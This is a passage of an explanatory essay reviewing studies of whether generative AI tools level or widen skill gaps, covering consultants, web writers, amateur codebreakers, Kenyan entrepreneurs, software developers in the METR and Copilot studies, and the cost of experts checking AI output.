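When everyone later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, a frame that helps people lift heavier loads only while they wear it. This seems to differ from the call centre, where workers stayed faster during outages, but those workers had used their tool for months, while the consultants had spent only three hours on data science, which is little time to learn it.

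Before and after the tasks, the researchers also showed people various problems and asked which ones ChatGPT could solve. Afterward, those who had used ChatGPT guessed less accurately than those who had not, and were more overconfident about its abilities, even though they had just spent hours on tasks designed so that it would fail without help. Trial and error may therefore be a slow way to learn the limits of what ChatGPT can do, at least for people who can't tell when it has made an error.

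The experiment involved 986 consultants, but the abstract gives the number as 573, and only 487 submitted work that the researchers could compare with the data scientists'. If consultants with ChatGPT dropped out less often than those without it, or for different reasons, the comparison between the groups is less reliable than a randomised design would suggest. Wiles and colleagues also did not test whether consultants could complete a whole data-science project, which would include deciding what to predict and obtaining usable data.

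### How far a person is from the field

The consultants with some coding experience did better than those with none, which suggests that it matters how close a novice's existing knowledge is to the task. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The GenAI Wall Effect*. They call the gap between a person's occupation and the one a task belongs to "knowledge distance". For a supply contract, a lawyer who handles property sales is fairly close, while the furniture maker is far away.

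The experiment involved 78 employees of IG, a UK-based trading company. According to Fortune (2026), the task was to produce an article for the company's website, which is the regular job of its web analysts. Marketing specialists do related work but don't usually write these articles, and data scientists and software developers do neither. Everyone first planned an article's structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. Some had AI tools that the company had built for itself, and others had none.

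AI closed the gap more in planning than in writing, and more for the marketers than for the data scientists and developers. The researchers call the combined effect the GenAI wall. When people from a distant field had to write the whole article, AI did little to bring them closer to the web analysts.

A plausible reason is that a plan is short and follows a standard pattern, so the model can supply most of it and a reader can take it in quickly. Writing the article requires hundreds of small decisions about what to include, what readers already know and which claims need care, and somebody has to recognise when the model's sentence isn't quite right. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter, a publication about work, that in a field people do not understand, "we are just performing at the baseline of the model". They might catch something blatantly wrong, but they can't improve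 the rest. This fits Noy and Zhang's results, in which professionals who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw answers.

The sample is small, though. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* reports 12 web analysts and 26 marketing specialists. If half the web analysts had AI, each half contained six people, and one unusually good writer could shift the average noticeably. With only two groups of outsiders, it is also hard to locate a wall or tell it from a gradual slope. Data scientists and developers probably write less than marketers, too, so the gap may reflect writing skill rather than distance from the subject. The finding that distance matters is believable, partly because Wiles and colleagues found something similar with far more people, but the experiment can't show how much it matters.

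### Amateurs who solved old ciphers

If people working outside their field perform at the model's own level, they will improve whenever the model does. An amateur using a model that is better than the specialists could then outperform them. This seems to have happened in the small field of historical codebreaking in the autumn of 2026.

The best-known case involves an 1809 message to one of Napoleon's generals about the positions of French and allied troops. Nobody had fully read its two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters for 217 years. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of it from a 1969 French army journal, and the model solved it in about six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that the model both transcribed the marks and broke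 the code, jobs that different specialists normally do. Church needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Some used Anthropic's models. In *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, the blogger prinz (2026) described another success, with German radio messages from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers.

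The German method shows why this kind of problem suits AI. The sender fills a square table with letters and digits, starting with a secret key word such as HOUSE. The letters A, D, F, G, V and X label the rows and columns, so each letter of the message becomes a pair of these labels. With HOUSE as the key, P becomes FX and R becomes GD. A different key word produces a different table, so trying the wrong key on a long message gives nonsense. Anyone who gets readable German about military matters has almost certainly found the right key.

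So the answer to a cipher is largely self-checking, and Church could see that the solution had worked without having to understand each step. More importantly, the model could use the same test as it worked, discarding bad guesses and trying others without asking anyone. Church told reporters, "What AI mostly brings is persistence." Persistence helps much more when you can tell whether each attempt has succeeded. Codebreaking by hand can take weeks, and historians had mostly left such messages alone because they had more important problems to solve.

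An amateur working on a cipher also avoids the other difficulties in this section. Someone else had identified the problem and listed it. The scan contained nearly everything the model needed, so Church could not leave out a vital detail, as someone describing symptoms might. A failed attempt used some computing time but harmed nobody, and once the text was readable there was nothing left to carry out.

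Church still spent several evenings going over the result, then asked Tomokiyo, an expert, to verify it. Experts check the work in most fields, but here checking a proposed solution takes a small part of the effort of finding one, while checking a contract or a business plan can take nearly as long as writing it.

The timber contract has almost none of these advantages. A thirty-day notice period looks normal, and the furniture maker will find out it was too short only when the mill ends the agreement. The model can't try a hundred versions to see which one works. The consultants' brand problem had a right answer only because the researchers had built one into it. A real company that invests in the wrong brand may never learn what the other one would have earned.

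A project at Notre-Dame in Paris falls somewhere in between. Historians there have trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of Latin from the cathedral's medieval archives, which would take several decades by hand. It reads 88% to 94% of the characters correctly, but no single key can confirm that a whole page is right. The notaries who wrote the minutes used abbreviations and technical vocabulary, and an amateur would often not notice that a word was doubtful. The project has still been a great success, because the historians mostly want to search the archive and can tolerate some errors.

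Some ciphers also remain unsolved, and Tomokiyo expects a few to stay that way for years because there is less relevant material to help AI solve them. Very short messages would also be hard, since several different keys can each produce a readable sentence, and only someone who knows the period could say which one makes sense.

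## When experts gain more, and why studies disagree

An amateur could solve an old cipher because a readable message proves that the key is right. Most jobs offer no such proof, so somebody has to decide which of the model's suggestions to use. People who are good at the job may choose better, in which case AI can widen the gap between strong and weak workers. Several studies have found this, although some of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers.

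### Kenyan businesses that got the same advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on 640 small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms, fast-food restaurants and internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for one year. The researchers randomly gave half of the owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, which only one owner later mentioned. The researchers then surveyed everyone about revenue and profits four times over two months.

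On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger. In the working paper, a gain as large as the strong businesses' would occur by chance about one time in fourteen if the assistant had no effect.

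Otis and colleagues checked whether the strong owners had asked better questions. They trained a model to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the assistant's replies. The two groups had asked similar things and received similar advice.

Strong and weak owners used the assistant's advice differently. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions and could act on only a few. Among weak owners without the assistant, 39% described advertising or cutting prices, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those who had it. This is risky advice for a struggling business. Suppose a café sells 100 meals a day at $2 each, and each costs $1.50 to make. If it cuts the price by 10%, its profit per meal falls from 50 cents to 30, and it has to sell 167 meals a day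 to make the same profit. Strong owners more often chose something specific to their business, such as finding another source of electricity during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access". That is plausible, but the researchers sorted owners by earnings, not knowledge. A weak business may have a bad location, or too little cash to try the better suggestions. The owners were also mostly beginners, so the study compares better and worse performers among people with little experience. The analysis of the owners' choices also relies on their own descriptions in surveys.

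### Beginners who use AI more and get less from it

There is far more data on software. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied 160,097 developers in six countries, who made more than 30 million commits (saved changes to a project's code) between 2019 and 2024. All the projects used the programming language Python and were open-source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code.

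Such data doesn't show who used AI, so the researchers trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They collected functions (self-contained blocks of code), mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. One AI model described each function in English, and a second wrote new code from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. Given one function of each kind, the program rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

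By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. People who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers for 27%. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's commits across quarters and found that an increase from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. All of the gain came from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Senior developers also tried more new combinations of libraries, which are ready-made packages of code. The researchers suggest that senior developers understand AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner.

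The study is large, but it did not assign AI use at random. A developer with a free month might both write more code and experiment more with AI, which would look like a gain from AI. Errors in detecting AI code, by contrast, make the effects look smaller than they are. If the detection program misclassifies beginners' code more often than experts', the study would underestimate beginners' gain by more.

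Commits are also a rough measure of output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. Daniotti and colleagues leave code quality to future research.

At Microsoft, by contrast, employees with shorter service appeared to gain more, though the difference could easily have been chance. The two studies define newcomers differently. Someone in their first year on GitHub may be learning to program, while a new Microsoft employee has already passed the company's interviews. AI may help competent newcomers a lot and beginners very little.

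### Coding agents and what the user brings

Daniotti's data end before most developers had coding agents, which might require less expertise from their users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

A Claude model read each session and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who usually corrected whom. Because the rating is for the task rather than the job title, an accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script must enforce and catching the case it gets wrong.

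The model also judged whether each session had succeeded. A success counted as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%, with most of the improvement between novice and intermediate. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject, so experts choosing easier tasks does not fully explain the gap.

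Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert message led to 12 actions by Claude and about 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic notes that experts get stuck on harder problems, which makes their advantage more striking.

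A background in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An agent seems to replace much of a programmer's knowledge of code, but less of what a user needs to know about the problem.

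Anthropic's figures have serious limits, though. Its own model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session goes wrong and Claude keeps correcting the user, the user looks like a novice partly because the session went wrong. Experts may also run tests and save their work more often, which makes their successes easier to verify. On the looser measure of at least partial success, novices reach 77% and users rated intermediate or higher reach 91% to 92%. That gap is about as large in points as the gap on the stricter measure, but much smaller as a ratio. Anthropic also sells the product and did not observe whether anyone later used the code.

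The study also doesn't measure who gained more, because it includes nobody working without Claude. The unaided success rates are unknown, but suppose they were 1% for novices and 25% for experts. With Claude, novices reached 15% and experts 33%, so novices would have gained 14 points and experts 8. Experts would still be well ahead, but Claude would have narrowed the gap.

A small experiment suggests that skill with AI may matter separately from knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly in engineering, to spend at least nine hours over three days learning how language models work. The researchers randomly assigned some to study with only the free version of ChatGPT, and others to use anything except language models. ChatGPT raised exam scores on average. Neither grades nor prior knowledge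 predicted who gained most. Students who were good at prompting the model, and at filtering and checking its answers, gained a lot, while those who weren't gained little or did worse.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's emphasis on knowledge of the subject. But Anthropic's model identified experts partly by how precisely they directed Claude and what they asked it to verify, which is close to what Anand and Idan call "AI Interaction Competence". The two studies may be measuring much the same thing. The students rated themselves on this competence, so confidence may explain part of the result. Novices who also got a simple outline of the topics to study had more even results, which suggests that some of the missing skill is easy to supply.

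### When AI costs an expert time

Experts can also lose from AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, at an average of two hours each. When they used AI, it was mostly Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

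Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and outside machine-learning researchers 38%.

Even a useful AI tool can slow someone down. It saves time only if prompting, checking and expected repairs (the chance of an error multiplied by the time to fix it) take less time than doing the job alone. Suppose a developer can do a job alone in 60 minutes, while prompting takes 10 minutes and checking takes 25. If the AI gets it wrong half the time, and a wrong answer means starting again, the expected total is 10 + 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 minutes, which is 5 minutes slower than working alone. If the chance of an error falls to 0.2, the expected total is 10 + 25 + 0.2 × 60 = 47 minutes, which is 13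 minutes faster. The break-even point is an error chance of about 0.42.

The METR trial was on the wrong side of that line. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they kept. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. The acceptance rate isn't the same as the error chance in the calculation, since rejecting one suggestion doesn't mean redoing the whole task, but it suggests that errors were common enough to matter.

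Experts differ from novices in the last term, the time a person needs alone. Suppose a newcomer to the project would need 180 minutes to do the same job alone, and just as long to repair a wrong answer. Even with an error chance of one half, the expected total is 10 + 25 + 0.5 × 180 = 125 minutes, so the newcomer saves 55. The trial's developers already knew their projects well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. They also reported that the AI missed unwritten knowledge about the project, which is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

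However, the calculation assumes that the newcomer's 25-minute check catches every error. A newcomer who misses one appears to have finished in 35 minutes, and somebody else fixes it later. In the METR trial, other contributors usually reviewed the finished work, and its quality was similar with and without AI. The experts' recorded times therefore included the time they spent checking their own work.

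The trial had no novices, so it did not directly test who gains more. If anything, its finding that experts lost time fits the levelling studies better than it fits Daniotti's result for senior developers. The two results may still be compatible. Developers with years on GitHub have not necessarily spent them on one project, and senior developers who work in unfamiliar code might gain a lot. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know.

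### Why METR distrusts its own repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with later tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported problems with it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

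Both ranges include no effect, but METR (2026) considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty by hand.

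The choice of tasks a developer submits to a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of about two-thirds. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

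METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Others left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten a lot. One would expect this pattern if the withheld tasks were the ones where AI helps most.

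METR concludes that AI probably sped these developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. There is reason to believe the speedup grew, because developers can expect to spend less time on repairs if models make fewer mistakes, and they lose no time waiting if they can do something else while the agent works. Checking time is harder to reduce, because the developer still has to read the result.

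Time may also be the wrong thing to measure. A researcher with AI might build an interactive chart that they would never have made by hand. METR distinguishes between how much AI speeds up the tasks people used to do, how much it speeds up the tasks they now choose, and how much more valuable it makes their work. These can differ greatly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is sceptical that the gain is this large, with good reason, since developers in the first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

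Counts of code are just as open to dispute. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

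### How better AI can narrow a gap and then widen it

Studies could still disagree on who gains more even if their measurements were perfect. Benzell and Myers (2025) show this with a simple model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. Each job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills in the two. Because the skills multiply, being poor at one task reduces the value of being good at the other. AI can do one of the tasks at a certain skill level, and workers hand that task over only if the AI is better at it than they are.

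Suppose a lawyer's job consists of drafting and of judging what a client needs. The senior lawyer has a skill of 4 in drafting and 8 in judgment, and the junior has 1 and 2. Without AI, the senior produces √(4 × 8) = 5.66 and the junior √(1 × 2) = 1.41. The AI does only the drafting.

| AI's drafting level | Senior's output | Junior's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
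| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

At level 4, the AI drafts much better than the junior but no better than the senior, so only the junior gains and the gap shrinks. Above 4, the senior hands over the drafting too, and the lawyers then differ only in judgment. Each further improvement in the AI helps the senior twice as much as the junior, because it is multiplied by better judgment. The gap grows again, while the ratio stays at 2.

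With the same lawyers and the same job, an experiment would show levelling if it used the level-4 model and a wider gap if it used the level-16 model. With a level-9 model, the gap would be exactly the same as without AI, which might look as if the tool had no effect.

In this example the senior is better at both tasks. The result can change if people who are better at one task tend to be worse at the other. Suppose one lawyer has 4 in drafting and 1 in judgment, while a colleague has 1 and 2. The first produces 2 and the second 1.41, a gap of 0.59. If an AI can do the judgment task at level 2, the first lawyer hands that task over and produces √(4 × 2) = 2.83. The colleague gains nothing, because the AI is no better at judgment than they are. The gap more than doubles, to 1.41, without narrowing first. If the AI did the drafting at level 4 instead, the colleague would produce 2.83 and overtake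 the first lawyer, who would still produce 2.

So the findings depend on how skills are correlated in the group that researchers study. Among 1,618 Americans in a national survey, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between scores on the maths and verbal parts of the SAT, a college entrance test. The correlation was weaker in some fields, such as legal services, but not negative in any. Within a firm, though, two skills may be negatively correlated even if they are positively correlated in the population. For example, a firm that hires people of similar overall value will tend to employ weak drafters only if they are good with clients.

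Benzell and Myers also list ten experiments and natural experiments. Seven found that AI narrowed the gap, including those on customer support, professional writing and consulting. The three that found it widened the gap covered investment analysis, debating and the Kenyan businesses. Benzell and Myers think most found narrowing because the skills involved go together and the AI was better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best. If they are right, some of the seven results will reverse as models improve.

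The model assumes that workers know when the AI is better than they are. If they did, AI could never make anyone worse off, yet the weak Kenyan businesses lost money, and many of the Boston consultants accepted a wrong answer they could have avoided. The model also assumes that checking the AI's work takes no time, but it took a good deal in METR's trial. So the model explains why strong workers might gain more, but not why weaker ones might lose.

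### What sorts the studies

The table sets the main studies beside each other. The last column gives the result only for the people each study included.

| Study | AI and date | Task | Who judged the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Chat suggestions, 2020–21 | Customer support | The worker, then the customer within minutes | Weakest gained most |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT, early 2023 | Short business writing | Graders; many writers changed little | Weaker writers gained more |
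| Cruces and colleagues | Chat assistant with GPT-4.1, late 2025 | One business problem, with documents supplied | An AI grader; most users pasted the answer | Less educated gained more |
| Otis and colleagues | Chat assistant with GPT-4, 2023 | Running a business | The owner, then the market | Strong may have gained, weak lost |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Various tools, to end of 2024 | Open-source Python | Mostly the developer | Senior developers gained, no clear gain for beginners |
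| Anthropic | Claude Code, an agent, 2025–26 | Coding and related work | The user; a Claude model rated success | Experts succeeded more often, gains unknown |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor, early 2025 | Large, familiar projects | The developer, then project reviewers | Experts slower, no novices |
| METR | Later tools, from August 2025 | Large and small projects | The developer | Experts probably faster, no novices |

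The type of task explains much of the disagreement between studies. Noy and Zhang's writers could hand in nearly anything ChatGPT produced, because it was reliably good at press releases and short reports. Cruces and colleagues gave people a harder problem, but the answer was in documents the assistant already had. The Kenyan business owners had no such documents, and whether a discount would work depended on local conditions the model had no information about.

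Who judges the output seems to matter at least as much. Dang and Nguyen point out that in the studies where AI widened gaps or did harm, the user, not the organisation that supplied the tool, decided what to accept and how far to rely on it. But Noy and Zhang's writers also decided for themselves, and accepting everything did them no harm. So the user's judgment probably matters only when the model's output is a mixture of good and bad. Then a person who can tell the difference gains more, and one who can't may end up worse off than with no advice. In the call centre, the supplier had already done part of the sorting by training the tool on the best workers' chats, and customers soon showed whether a suggestion had worked.

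The difference between a chat tool and an agent is harder to assess. With a chat tool, the user has to find out whether the output works. A coding agent can run its program, find errors and fix them, which makes mistakes less likely and reduces the checking the user has to do. This should help novices, and the small gap between programmers and other professionals in Anthropic's data suggests that it does. But an agent can test its work only against the goals it was given. In Benzell and Myers's terms, it may already write code better than most of its users, so the differences between users would come from how well they understand the problem.

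The size of an effect depends most on the model's date, and two models from the same company can differ a lot. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting AI models, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

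However, a model's date alone does not determine whether AI narrows or widens the gap between novices and experts. Researchers found that the gap narrowed with a model from 2020 and with one from 2025, and in 2023 they found both narrowing and widening with models from the same company. The studies differ in several of these respects at once, so nobody can say how much each contributes. METR's pilot holds the task fixed and assigns the model at random, which would separate the effect of the model's date from the other differences. To show who gains most, it would also need both novices and experts, with a group of each working without AI.

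## Who checks the work, and what it costs them

People who use AI for their own work, like the experienced developers in METR's trial, spend their own time checking its output. In an organisation, one person often produces the work and another checks it, so AI can save a novice time while taking up more of a specialist's. But in the call centre, where customers soon found out whether a suggestion worked, customers asked for a manager less often once workers had the AI tool. Contracts, software changes and market reports can rarely be tested so quickly, so someone who knows the subject has to read them.

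### Why checking doesn't get cheaper

AI speeds up the junior lawyer's drafting by saving the typing and the search for standard wording, but it does little for the senior lawyer, who never had to do those tasks. To check whether thirty days' notice is enough, the senior has to learn how long the furniture maker would need to find other timber, work out what the clause lets the mill do, and compare the two. This takes most of the reasoning needed to write a good clause.

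A draft written without AI also helped the checker, because a clumsy clause showed where the junior had struggled. With AI, a clause reads smoothly whether or not the junior understood it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor to newcomers in open-source software who had the same problem. The mentor used to see from a submission what had confused its author, but now "these gaps are smeared by LLM" (a large language model, the technology behind chatbots).

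The checker also doesn't know how many errors there are, if any, so they have to read to the end. If the timber contract has 45 clauses and the senior needs two minutes for each, that takes an hour and a half. If they knew that exactly one clause was wrong, they could stop when they found it, after about 46 minutes on average.

Better AI doesn't shorten this reading. If half of the drafts contain an error, the senior reads for three hours per error found, and if a better model cuts that to one draft in ten, the figure rises to fifteen hours. Once errors are rare enough, the reading is no longer worth it. Suppose the senior's time costs $400 an hour, so a check costs $600, and a missed error costs $20,000. If the senior catches every error, checking every draft pays as long as more than 3% of drafts contain one (600 divided by 20,000).

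The threshold depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. If the mill ends the contract and the client sues, the law firm has to answer for the clause, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The senior who approved it may lose the client and some of their reputation, while the junior can say that a senior reviewed it. So the senior has good reason to keep checking drafts long after most of them are fine.

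### When expert checkers are scarce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic theory on this difference. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) In their model, a firm can safely give a task to AI only if the AI does it for less than a person's wage and somebody can check the result for less than the firm is willing to spend on checking. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing the task. The cost of checking depends on people:

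cost of checking = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's pay, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work is good, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer finds out in seconds that a program won't run, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can foresee problems.

However, experts also cost more. Catalini and colleagues consider the case where pay is proportional to experience, S, raised to a power ζ (zeta). Suppose a checker with S = 1 earns $50 an hour and needs eight hours, which costs $400. A checker with S = 4 needs two hours. If ζ is 1, the second checker earns $200 an hour and the check still costs $400. If ζ is 1.5, the rate is $400 an hour and the check costs $800. If ζ is 0.5, the rate is $100 an hour and the check costs $200. The conclusion that the most expert checking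 is also the most expensive therefore holds only if ζ is above 1, meaning that pay rises faster than experience. This may be true of star surgeons and partners in law firms, but it isn't obviously true of senior programmers or editors.

The formula also assumes that experience affects only a checker's speed, so an inexperienced checker takes longer but finds the same errors. When ζ is above 1, this means the firm would do best to hire the least experienced checker available. In practice, a junior could fail to find the error in the notice clause however long they spent on it. If only a few people can recognise an error, checkers are scarce regardless of how their pay changes. A shortage of expert checkers is therefore more plausible than the formula implies.

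I doubt the role of t more. The formula doubles the cost of checking a contract if its flaws take two years to appear instead of one, although the senior reads the same 45 clauses. Catalini and colleagues justify this by counting the time the checker is responsible for the outcome as well as the time spent reading. That is sensible for an investor who stays with a company for years, but it overstates the cost for a lawyer who reads the contract once and moves on.

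The theory is most useful for understanding what firms do when checking AI output costs too much. They may keep using AI without checking its output if they face no penalty for mistakes. If mistakes are expensive, as in medicine or finance, they hire experts to check it. As the volume grows, those experts cannot read everything, so they have to check samples or rely on automated tests.

### One expert and ten juniors

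Suppose ten juniors together send an expert 20 items a week, and each takes an hour to check. In a 40-hour week, the expert has 20 hours left for their own work. Then the juniors get AI and their output rises by 26%, the increase Cui and colleagues found among developers who used Copilot.

| Situation | Items a week | Hours per check | Hours spent checking | Hours left for own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
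| Before AI | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Output up 26% | 25.2 | 1 | 25.2 | 14.8 |
| Output up 26%, checks 20% longer | 25.2 | 1.2 | 30.2 | 9.8 |
| Output doubled | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 |

If each check takes as long as before, the expert loses about a quarter of the time they had for their own work. If each check takes 20% longer, perhaps because errors are harder to spot in smooth prose, they lose about half of it. If output doubles, checking takes up all their time, and beyond that point unchecked items pile up.

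The team can still gain. In the second row, it gets 5.2 more items and gives up 5.2 hours of the expert's own work, so it gains if a checked item is worth more than an hour of that work. In the third row, it gives up 10.2 hours for the same 5.2 items, so an item has to be worth almost two hours for the team to break even. If an expert hour is worth $300 and a checked item $400, the team gains about $520 a week in the second row and loses about $990 in the third.

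If output grows by a share g and each check takes a share s longer, the expert's added checking time per extra item is ((1 + g)(1 + s) − 1) / g times as long as a check used to take. With g = 0.26 and s = 0.2, this is 1.97. If output grows by only 5% and checks still take 20% longer, it is 5.2, because the longer checks apply to all the old items as well. A small gain in the juniors' output can therefore add more checking time per extra item than a large one.

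The expert would have 20 hours left if each check of the 25.2 items took about 48 minutes. Or the juniors could keep sending 20 items, which would now take them about a fifth less time, and use the time saved to compare each draft with the client's documents. But a firm that counts items will see ten people producing 26% more and one expert producing less, and may misjudge the expert.

### Copilot in Microsoft's open-source projects

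Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this shift in real projects. The preview of Copilot that GitHub released in June 2021 officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects written mainly in those languages with 1,095 written in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the release. They focused on Microsoft because its employees were among the few people with access to the preview.

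Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. For a given number of pull requests, they also needed 2.4% more rework, measured as the number of changes made after the first submission.

The researchers then sorted 1,699 contributors by how many commits they had made before the release. Those in the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits afterwards and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter, whom the researchers call core developers, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests but made 19% fewer commits of their own. The 19% comes from two estimates in logarithms. Copilot's release raised commits by 0.142 for the other contributors, and the effect for core developers was 0.357 lower. The net effect for core developers is therefore −0.215, which is a 19% drop because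 e^−0.215 is about 0.81.

The fall in core developers' own coding is statistically clear, but the rise in their reviewing is not. An increase that large would appear by chance about one time in twelve, and the plausible range includes zero. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. For reviewing to explain the whole drop, each extra review would have to displace about sixteen commits. Core developers may have spent longer on every review, which the count doesn't measure, but something else probably reduced their coding too.

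One possible explanation is that luck evened out, which would produce the same pattern even if Copilot had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this in the call centre. Comparing core developers with equally active developers in languages Copilot didn't support would remove the problem, but Xu and colleagues' main equation has no term for how that second group changed. They also couldn't see who used Copilot, only which language people worked in.

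The study also covered the early, autocomplete version of Copilot. Submissions written with a 2026 agent may each need less repair, but one person can submit far more of them. The study is decent evidence that occasional contributors produced more and that their work needed more revision, but weaker evidence that reviewing kept the experts from coding.

### What happens to AI-made code submissions

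By 2025, contributors had much stronger tools. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 widely used open-source projects and more than 1.2 million pull requests. Their paper's title refers to a DDoS, an attack that shuts down a website by flooding it with requests. They used the 2023–2024 trend to predict what 2025 would have looked like without the spread of AI tools, then compared that with what happened.

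Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 more a week across the sample. Maintainers, who run a project and decide what goes into it, accepted roughly two-fifths of the pull requests from one-time contributors, 18% below the predicted share of roughly half. But one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Repeat contributors sent nearly all the rest, so they created most of the extra reading for maintainers. Their acceptance rate fell by only 3.45%.

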